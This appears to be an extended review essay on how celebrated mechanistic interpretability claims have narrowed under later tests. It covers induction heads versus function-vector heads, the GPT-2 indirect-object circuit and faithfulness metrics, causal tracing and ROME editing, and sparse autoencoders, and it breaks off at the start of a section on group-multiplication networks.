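Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might do much more than copy names, and might be the mechanism for "the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. Their proposal included "fuzzy" induction, in which a head matches something similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed the match. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect. Others expressed less uncertainty. Elhage and colleagues had already called the heads an apparent "central driver" of in-context learning in models of all sizes, and Quanta Magazine (2022) linked them to abilities such as arithmetic.

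The team measured in-context learning with a score: the model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Later papers often reverse the sign, so that a larger number means a larger improvement. An improvement of 0.4 nats, which was typical of the trained models, means the correct token is on average about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

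The paper makes six arguments:

1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together. In models with more than one layer, the improvement from token 50 to token 500 rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump.
2. A change to the architecture moves both. The team let each head mix the key at one position with the key before it, as s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁, where training chooses s between 0 and 1. This makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it sooner.
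3. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduces the improvement. In small attention-only models, almost all of it seemed to come from these heads.
4. Some induction heads also do more abstract things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head linked corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another read lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right combination.
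5. The mechanism ought to help. A head that searches for earlier cases has more to work with as the text gets longer, and it could in principle match meanings as well as exact tokens.
6. Small and large models look alike on all the team's measurements, so the simplest explanation is that they use the same mechanism.

The authors graded how well each argument supports the claim about the majority of in-context learning:

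| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timing | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changed architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| 4. Abstract examples | None | None | Plausibility |
| 5. Mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
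| 6. Continuity | None | None | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the overall grade depends mostly on timing, and the team had no ablations of its full-scale models. It had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. The team also suggested an alternative explanation, that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction possible along with many other mechanisms.

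Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model depends on it now, but not that the ability developed because the head formed, as Barez and colleagues point out. The second argument rests on changing when the heads can form, which is better evidence that their formation caused the ability to develop. But the experiment shows that an easier route to induction is enough to produce the improvement, and a large model may have other routes as well.

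### Two things called in-context learning

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean a model's ability to do a task after seeing a few examples of it. They measure it by few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers a new case correctly. Olsson and colleagues considered this measure but chose a broader one, lower loss late in a text, because it didn't depend on a particular selection of tasks. They expected the two to go together on average.

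A model can get better at predicting a text as it goes on without being able to learn a task from examples. A long article that keeps repeating the same names, for instance, becomes easier to predict. But a head that only copies can't complete the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because the answer, "Cairo", doesn't appear in it.

The team's analysis of *Harry Potter* shows that much of the loss measure comes from repetition. Most of the changes during the window of rapid improvement involved repeated tokens. The models became much better at finishing "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

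### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two other teams had discovered. These heads produce function vectors, which are lists of numbers that each represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding a function vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples.

To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt first recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its recorded average. A head's function-vector score is how much this replacement raises the probability of the correct answer.

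One study scored every attention head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families on both induction and function vectors. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the leading function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

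This correlation makes simple ablations misleading. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score will probably remove many of the important function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice, replacing the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with their averages and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In the first version, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. In the second, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when ablating function-vector heads.

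With this precaution, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally. This trend is a serious problem for the original claim, which extrapolated from small models to large ones.

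One objection is that the spared function-vector heads may also perform induction, in which case the second version of the experiment underestimates induction's contribution. Yin and Steinhardt considered this possibility, but thought it fitted poorly with their finding that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still did substantial damage.

Sparing function-vector heads also explains some results that seem to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's. Sabry and Belz ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of a one-billion-parameter model, and its few-shot score on a set of simple tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they ablated random heads. They didn't spare function-vector heads, so their result agrees with the first version of Yin and Steinhardt's experiment. In their smallest model, ablating random heads raised the score by 17.0%, so individual figures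 are quite noisy.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the more careful ablations on three newly trained models of about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew from four layers by duplicating blocks of layers, and one applied a single block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

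But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one, at least when the team ablated a larger share of the heads. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. How much of a behaviour induction heads explain therefore depends partly on how engineers build the model, so no single figure is likely to be right for all transformers.

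### Do models need induction heads first?

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No induction head had started out as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

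Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, called Hapax, they ignored the loss at every position where the model could have predicted the token by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. This excluded about 32% of the training tokens. Training therefore rewarded copying much less, and Hapax's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

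A control showed that less training alone didn't cause this. A model trained with the same number of positions ignored at random repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. The Hapax model's accuracy was 13.3%. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 for induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the sudden change early in training disappeared.

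The team then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers they can't normally copy from the prompt, such as naming capitals or translating words. The Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. But in some tasks only a few answers are possible, so the right one sometimes appears in one of the prompt's examples by chance. When the team excluded such cases, the Hapax model rose to 22.1% and the ordinary model fell to 15.1%. On the three tasks that involved whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent success there came from copying answers.

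Both models began learning these tasks at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and were important for its performance. This is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't require a burst of induction-head formation.

The Hapax result doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from induction heads, because the model could still copy a little and some of its heads still attended to the right places. The accuracies were low, and the main comparison used one random seed, though two more seeds and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

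Sabry and Belz tried the opposite, adding short sequences of repeated random tokens to the training text. In the smaller models, this made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but it didn't reliably improve few-shot performance at any size. Among the billion-parameter models, the one trained only on natural text did best on the simple tasks. This may be partly because the repeated sequences replaced useful text.

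### How much does the change of measure explain?

Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge that much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from using a different measure. When they measured the difference in loss instead of few-shot accuracy, the result reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement in loss late in the text more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in all three of their models.

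Training experiments also support the link between induction heads and the original measure. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training made the loss score worse, and encouraging it made the score better. The paper presents this as causal evidence about in-context learning in general, but it tested only the loss score. That matters because when Şahin and colleagues calculated the score using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement, and the Hapax model did at least as well.

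So the original claim may be roughly right about the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured. Nobody has shown that it is, because ablations that compare two kinds of head don't measure what share of the total either one provides. The quantity is also a difference between the losses at two positions. Kapl and colleagues found that removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions after the start of the text, so the subtraction cancels most of that damage. In their ordinary model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens, although the difference in loss suggested the opposite.

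The evidence therefore supports a smaller role for induction heads than first claimed. They account for much of the copying that makes long texts easier to predict. They may also account for most few-shot learning in very small models, but they don't in the larger models researchers have tested.

Someone could try to defend the broader claim by counting more heads as induction heads, since Olsson and colleagues included fuzzy matching. Later papers describe several candidates. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports "symbolic induction heads", which apply patterns to abstract symbols and whose outputs resemble function vectors. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports heads that infer the extra step of adding one when models are given sums whose answers are all one too high. These heads are separate from the function-vector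 heads.

Such heads may well do something similar to induction. But Olsson and colleagues required even their most abstract induction heads to pass the test with repeated random tokens, and Yin and Steinhardt used the same test to choose which heads to ablate. Dropping the requirement would protect the claim by making it about a different and much less clearly defined set of heads.

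## Which celebrated claims shrank, and what shrank them?

Besides the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, three celebrated claims about language models have shrunk. One is that a circuit of 26 attention heads explains how GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence. Another is that causal tracing experiments find where a model stores a fact. The broadest is that sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into its true units.

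### A circuit for the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. The team built 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, and the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of them. The indirect object's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable.

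The team claimed that the model finds all the names in the sentence, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left. It attributed this algorithm to 26 heads in seven classes:

- **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- **Previous-token heads** copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- **Induction heads** use that information to detect the repetition by a second route.
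- **S-inhibition heads** act at the end of the sentence. They read the result from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name.
- **Name-mover heads** attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
- **Negative name-mover heads** lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- **Backup name-mover heads** take over when an experimenter ablates the name movers.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another along chosen routes. The team also simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, and that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

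The team then tested the whole circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it, which is its faithfulness score. The experiment left the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task if every one after the first is removed.

Wang and colleagues also reported that the circuit failed their own test of completeness. If it included every head that matters, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. This was roughly true when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the circuit's logit difference as much as 3.09 away from the full model's.

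### How solid is the 87%?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections between heads at particular tokens, but had ablated whole heads. Ablating connections at those tokens, which matches the description better, gave a median score well over 100%. Using values from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

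A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4 in the model and 3 in the circuit for one sentence, and 1 in the model and 2 in the circuit for another. The model and the circuit both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we first calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gives substantially higher scores.

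The scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably occur when the model barely prefers either name, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. Even without them, the circuit matches the model much better on average than on individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation helps define the task a circuit must explain; they did not conclude that the circuit is wrong. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing the output with its average over similar sentences preserves this information. In tiny transformers compiled from known programs, three automatic search methods had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit because that circuit assumed zeros, while the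 searches used values from other inputs. Once the ablations matched, all three methods found the circuit perfectly. A faithfulness score such as 87% can therefore be informative, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the method used to measure it.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a higher faithfulness score at least identifies the better of two circuits. They swapped parts of published circuits to create alternatives of the same size, and called a circuit better if it gave the model's own answer more often on new prompts. For the indirect-object task, the worse alternative scored higher in 24.7% of pairs when they replaced ablated values with averages, and in 6.1% when they replaced them with values from other prompts.

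They blame the ablation for changing the inputs that the remaining heads receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 wrong preferences they selected for the test. But they also ablated the rest of the model when they measured which circuit was better, so the experiment compares two scores for an ablated circuit, and neither is a ground truth. The published circuit did well when the ablation used values from other prompts. Faithfulness ranked it wrongly in only 4.4% of comparisons, and the circuits in those pairs differed by an average of 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in 300.

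### What happens when both names repeat?

When both names appear twice in a sentence, the proposed algorithm should discard both and have nothing left to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the two parts of the sentence. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time.

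The circuit did even better than the model. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of the right name:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A circuit that outperforms the model explains it poorly. Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to the ablation. The original sentences never repeated "Mary", so the circuit has no connection that would pass information about a second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore keeps those heads from detecting the repetition, and they can only suppress "John", which happens to be correct. Adding ten connections for each extra "Mary" brought the circuit much closer to the model.

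The researchers found this encouraging because the new circuits reused all 26 heads, mostly in their old roles. This strongly supports the claim that these heads perform the task. But the model must also choose between two repeated names, which the three-step algorithm doesn't explain. The researchers found one head that mostly attends to whichever name came first, and did not explain the rest of how the model chooses.

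Wang and colleagues had already tried similar sentences, because their circuit suggested that a second "Mary" would cause errors. The model chose the wrong name in 23% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding a third "John" instead, as a control, produced errors in only 0.4%. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is some of the best evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition.

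The order of the names matters too. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to trace the same task. Its circuits agreed closely with the 26-head account but differed slightly depending on which name came first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, and the circuits formed two clear groups by name order. Both groups use the same name-mover head but feed it different signals. If the indirect object comes second, several heads seem to mark it as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the grouping doesn't depend on them.

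### Explaining the model's mistakes

A full explanation of how GPT-2 small does the task should also cover its occasional mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team as the study on ranking circuits, collected 884 errors from 100,000 prompts. With averages as replacement values, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

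The model's errors are so rare that they barely affect an overall score. A rule that always named the right person would agree with the model on 99.1% of these prompts, slightly more than the circuit does. Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of their new prompts, but this may be weak support for the circuit, because a rule that uses no information about GPT-2 might score just as well.

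Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts by restoring 63 combinations of heads and token positions, which they had chosen using other data. On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. When the original circuit was instead biased towards the subject's name until it matched the larger one on the correct answers, it reproduced 20%. The errors therefore seem to come from specific computations that the original circuit leaves out.

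One of these involves the object being given, which the three-step algorithm does not depend on. In the larger circuit, replacing what the added heads had read from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The effect ran largely through the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, so the original account has the right heads but omits some of what influences them.

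Other circuits have the same weakness. Automatic methods found circuits for this task that reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors under the same ablation, even though some of these methods were designed to match all of the model's outputs, including wrong ones.

### How much of the circuit is left?

The best evidence for the circuit comes from other models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. They found name movers, S-inhibition heads and much the same division of labour in all of them. Individual heads changed roles during training. In the smallest of these models, one head stopped acting as a name mover after about 30 billion tokens, and other heads took over that role. But the importance of each step stayed fairly stable once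 the circuit had formed.

Duplicate-token heads, however, played no part in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Heads that lower the logits of repeated names hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mainly suppress the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models and a few simple tasks, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the circuit shares most of its components with a circuit that names the colour of an object mentioned earlier. The name movers may therefore be general copying heads that aren't specific to this task.

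In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran statistical tests on six published circuits. The circuits that programmers had built into a model met the ideal criteria, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Claims about the indirect-object circuit have likewise held up in part. The claims that its heads exist have survived, and so has the general plan of detecting a repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other, which holds across several models. The claim of an exact three-step algorithm has shrunk because it covers too few prompts, and the 87% share has shrunk because it depends on the method.

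### Where does a model store a fact?

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, published in 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues claimed to have found where language models store facts. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves its internal values.
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
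3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores one saved value, at one token and one layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the larger that value's effect.

Causal tracing starts from a damaged run and restores information, so it tests whether a value is sufficient to bring the answer back, while most tests of the indirect-object circuit destroy information in a working run. Miller and colleagues caution that random noise can push a model into states it doesn't normally reach.

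Restoring values in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect, and the MLP layers seemed responsible for much of it. Meng's team concluded that these MLP layers store the facts. To confirm this, they developed ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of a single MLP layer. For instance, one edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, often even when the question was reworded. This was persuasive because the edits appeared to work in the place that tracing had identified.

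If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effects are largest. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Editing success depended heavily on the choice of layer, but the tracing result for a given fact was almost no help in choosing one. After controlling for the layer edited, tracing effects explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in success. Editing five layers at once, to match the number that tracing restores, made little difference.

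They also tried to make the editing problem more like tracing. One variant, Fact Forcing, adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and requires the edit to produce the right answer anyway. The relationship between tracing and editing was strongest here, but tracing effects still explained only an additional 3% of the variance when they edited by fine-tuning, compared with about 1.5% in their other experiments. A poor match between the two problems therefore can't be the main reason tracing fails to predict editing.

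The best defence of tracing is that it shows which activations carry a fact while the model answers a question, whereas an edit only has to change the answer. An edit can do that at any point between the question and the answer, including after the model has retrieved the fact. This defence is reasonable, but it removes the original team's strongest evidence, because if edits work in many places, a successful edit in the middle layers doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

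Another reply is that choosing the right place to edit may matter more for durable edits than for quick ones. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues identified the components that look facts up by analysing the mechanism instead of relying on causal tracing. Edits to those components held up better when the team reworded the questions or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. This supports localization as a goal but gives little support to causal tracing as a method.

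Causal tracing showed that restoring a few values at the subject's last token can bring the answer back, and that observation has held up. But the claim that the method finds where a fact is stored has shrunk to the claim that it finds where information passes on the way to the answer.

### Are sparse autoencoder features the true units?

Gorton searched for missing curve detectors using a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as sums of a few learned directions. More broadly, researchers hope that such directions are better units of analysis than neurons. Barez and colleagues point out that the idea comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding.

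In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, which human raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024, researchers had extended the method to models with billions of parameters. An Anthropic team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed the feature at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

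These results support the claim that networks contain many interpretable directions, some of which influence the output. The idea that the features are the network's own units goes further. People more often assumed this than claimed it in print, and Bricken's team had noticed that larger autoencoders split some features into finer ones. But it is why many people found the method so exciting, since a complete list of true units would be a natural starting point for explaining everything else.

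If there were one true list of features, different autoencoders should find it. Biderman and colleagues point to a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders can learn different features from the same model when only the random seed changes. In one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features also appeared with other seeds. Also in 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Smaller ones missed information that larger ones captured, and the larger ones contained features that could be broken down further, such as an Einstein feature that split into parts related to science, Germany and fame. These results are strong evidence against a unique list, but many of the features could still be real.

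Other tests added comparisons that the early work had lacked. In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic interpretability scores were often about as high as for trained transformers, though the trained transformers' features tended to be more abstract. These scores measure whether someone can describe when a feature is active, and random networks preserve much of the structure of their input text. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

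In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether probes built on autoencoder features outperform ordinary probes, which read the activations directly. They used 113 datasets and focused on conditions that should favour good features, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

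Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 after trying to detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. Probes that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder did worse on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

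In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in February 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The restricted versions scored about as well as the normal ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), probing (0.69 compared with 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). On artificial data with known features, the normal autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The artificial data may be harder than real activations, or just different, and the restricted versions still learned their other parts from real activations. Even so, we can't tell from the usual scores whether an autoencoder has found the right features.

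Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the method is most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't suggest one that nobody has thought of. This is a good argument for using sparse autoencoders, but they could suggest useful ideas without finding a network's true units.

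Another reply is that the faults lie in current autoencoders, not in the idea of features. The survey by Barez and colleagues discusses newer designs as well as several of these faults, including duplicate features, instability across seeds and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. Better training may well fix some of the faults, but this defence becomes hard to refute if every failure counts against the autoencoder and never against the idea of features.

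However, the autoencoder-based circuits for the indirect-object task closely matched the account that Wang and colleagues had built from attention heads, and some of Gorton's directions matched known curve neurons. This agreement between methods suggests that many features capture something real, at least in those networks. The claim that autoencoders find a model's true units has shrunk to the claim that they find many interpretable directions, some of which affect what the model does.

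### Have the durable results faced the same tests?

Four kinds of test did most of the narrowing:

| Kind of test | What it narrowed |
|---|---|
| Changed metric | The indirect-object circuit's 87% share, and its fit to the model once errors counted separately |
| Changed inputs | The rule that the model discards every repeated name |
| Missing baseline | The value of interpretability and probing scores as evidence for autoencoder features |
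| Prediction of a separate outcome | Causal tracing as a guide to where facts are stored, and autoencoder features as a basis for detecting harmful requests |

Researchers have most often tested the durable results by changing the inputs. Induction heads still find the right token in random sequences, and curve detectors respond to rotated photographs and artificial drawings. For modular addition, researchers can check every possible input.

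Comparison with baselines is less consistent. The best induction heads score far higher than a random head would, so chance can't explain the result. Networks that learn modular addition start with weights spread over all frequencies and concentrate them in a few only with training. The best-known experiments on curve detectors apparently include no comparison with an untrained copy of InceptionV1. That comparison would be easy to run, and the results from random transformers are a good reason to run it.

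Changing the metric has narrowed some claims, including the Clock account of modular addition and how much in-context learning is credited to induction heads. It hasn't weakened the evidence that periodic features and induction heads exist.

Predicting a separate outcome is the hardest of these tests, and not all of the durable results have passed it. The Fourier account of modular addition passed a version of it when Swaroop's ideal waves repaired a network that had failed on unseen sums. Induction heads failed to predict few-shot ability in larger models, which is why the claim about in-context learning shrank. Curve detectors could be tested by removing them and checking whether InceptionV1 misclassifies the objects that depend most on curves, but the published account doesn't go beyond the hidden neurons.

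## Does full reverse engineering protect a claim?

A claim can be disputed even after researchers say they have fully reverse engineered a network. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. They wrote that they had reverse engineered the algorithm "completely", but another team repeated the experiment and concluded that the networks were doing something else. The study closely resembled the earlier modular-addition work. Chan and Nanda had worked on both, the networks were about as small, and researchers could again test them on every input. Working out the whole computation therefore may not be enough to explain why the modular-addition result lasted.

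### Rearranging cards

A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as one operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. For example, the six ways to rearrange a row of three cards, including leaving them as they are, form the group S3. Four cards give the 24 rearrangements of S4, five give the 120 of S5, and six give the 720 of S6.

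The product ab means doing b first and then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. If we swap the first two cards of A B C and then the last two, we get B C A. If we do the swaps in the opposite order, we get C A B. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols and must output ab. S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 such pairs.

The dispute is about whether networks solve this task with cosets or with representations. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two rearrangements of three cards that leave the last card in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into batches of equal size. In this case, we can sort the six rearrangements by where the last card goes, with two leaving it last, two moving it to the middle and two moving it to the front. We can also sort them by which card ends up last, which gives the other kind of coset. (Mathematicians call the two kinds left and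 right cosets.)

A representation assigns a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each rearrangement, so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of ab. For S3, we can put the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each rearrangement then rotates or reflects the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes that motion. A simpler representation, called the sign, assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Both are irreducible, meaning they contain no smaller representation. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including the sign and the "standard" one, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. In modular addition, the irreducible representations are rotations of a circle, and the entries of their matrices are the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found.

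### The case for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks do the following:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into their matrices.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives the matrix of ab.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights multiply this by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is the logit for c.

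The trace is largest for the rearrangement that does nothing, so the right answer gets the highest logit. In S3, the trace of the 2 × 2 matrix is 2 for doing nothing, 0 for a swap and −1 for moving all three cards. For modular addition, this is the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had proposed, because multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles.

The team offered four lines of evidence, mostly from one network with 128 neurons trained on S5. The first is that the algorithm predicts the logits. Traces from just the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only this approximation lowered the test loss by 70%.

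The embeddings also fitted the explanation. Of the 120 independent directions they could have used, just 17 held almost all of the variance in the input embeddings and about 94% of that in the output weights. One of these directions corresponds to the sign and the other 16 to the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix.

The neurons also fell into clear groups. Seven dealt with the sign, 119 dealt with the standard representation, and two were always off. The team could recover the matrix of ab from the neurons' activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

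Finally, ablations had the predicted effects. The network's loss was 0.0000024. When the team removed the directions in the neurons' activations that carry the standard matrix of ab, the loss rose to 7.55, far worse than guessing. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the entries of the product matrices, the loss fell by 70%.

The team then examined seven groups, including two used for modular addition, in simple networks and transformers. They concluded that all the networks used this algorithm, although different seeds led to different representations.

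This is about as much evidence as Nanda and colleagues had for modular addition, and it has the same weak point. The paper shows how neurons can multiply 1 × 1 matrices, but it doesn't show this for larger ones. In the neurons for the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, the matrix of ab explained only 11.3% of the variance, while the separate matrices of a and b explained about 77% between them. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that much of the remainder was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU, but they didn't derive the 4 × 4 multiplication from the weights.

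### A different algorithm in the same networks

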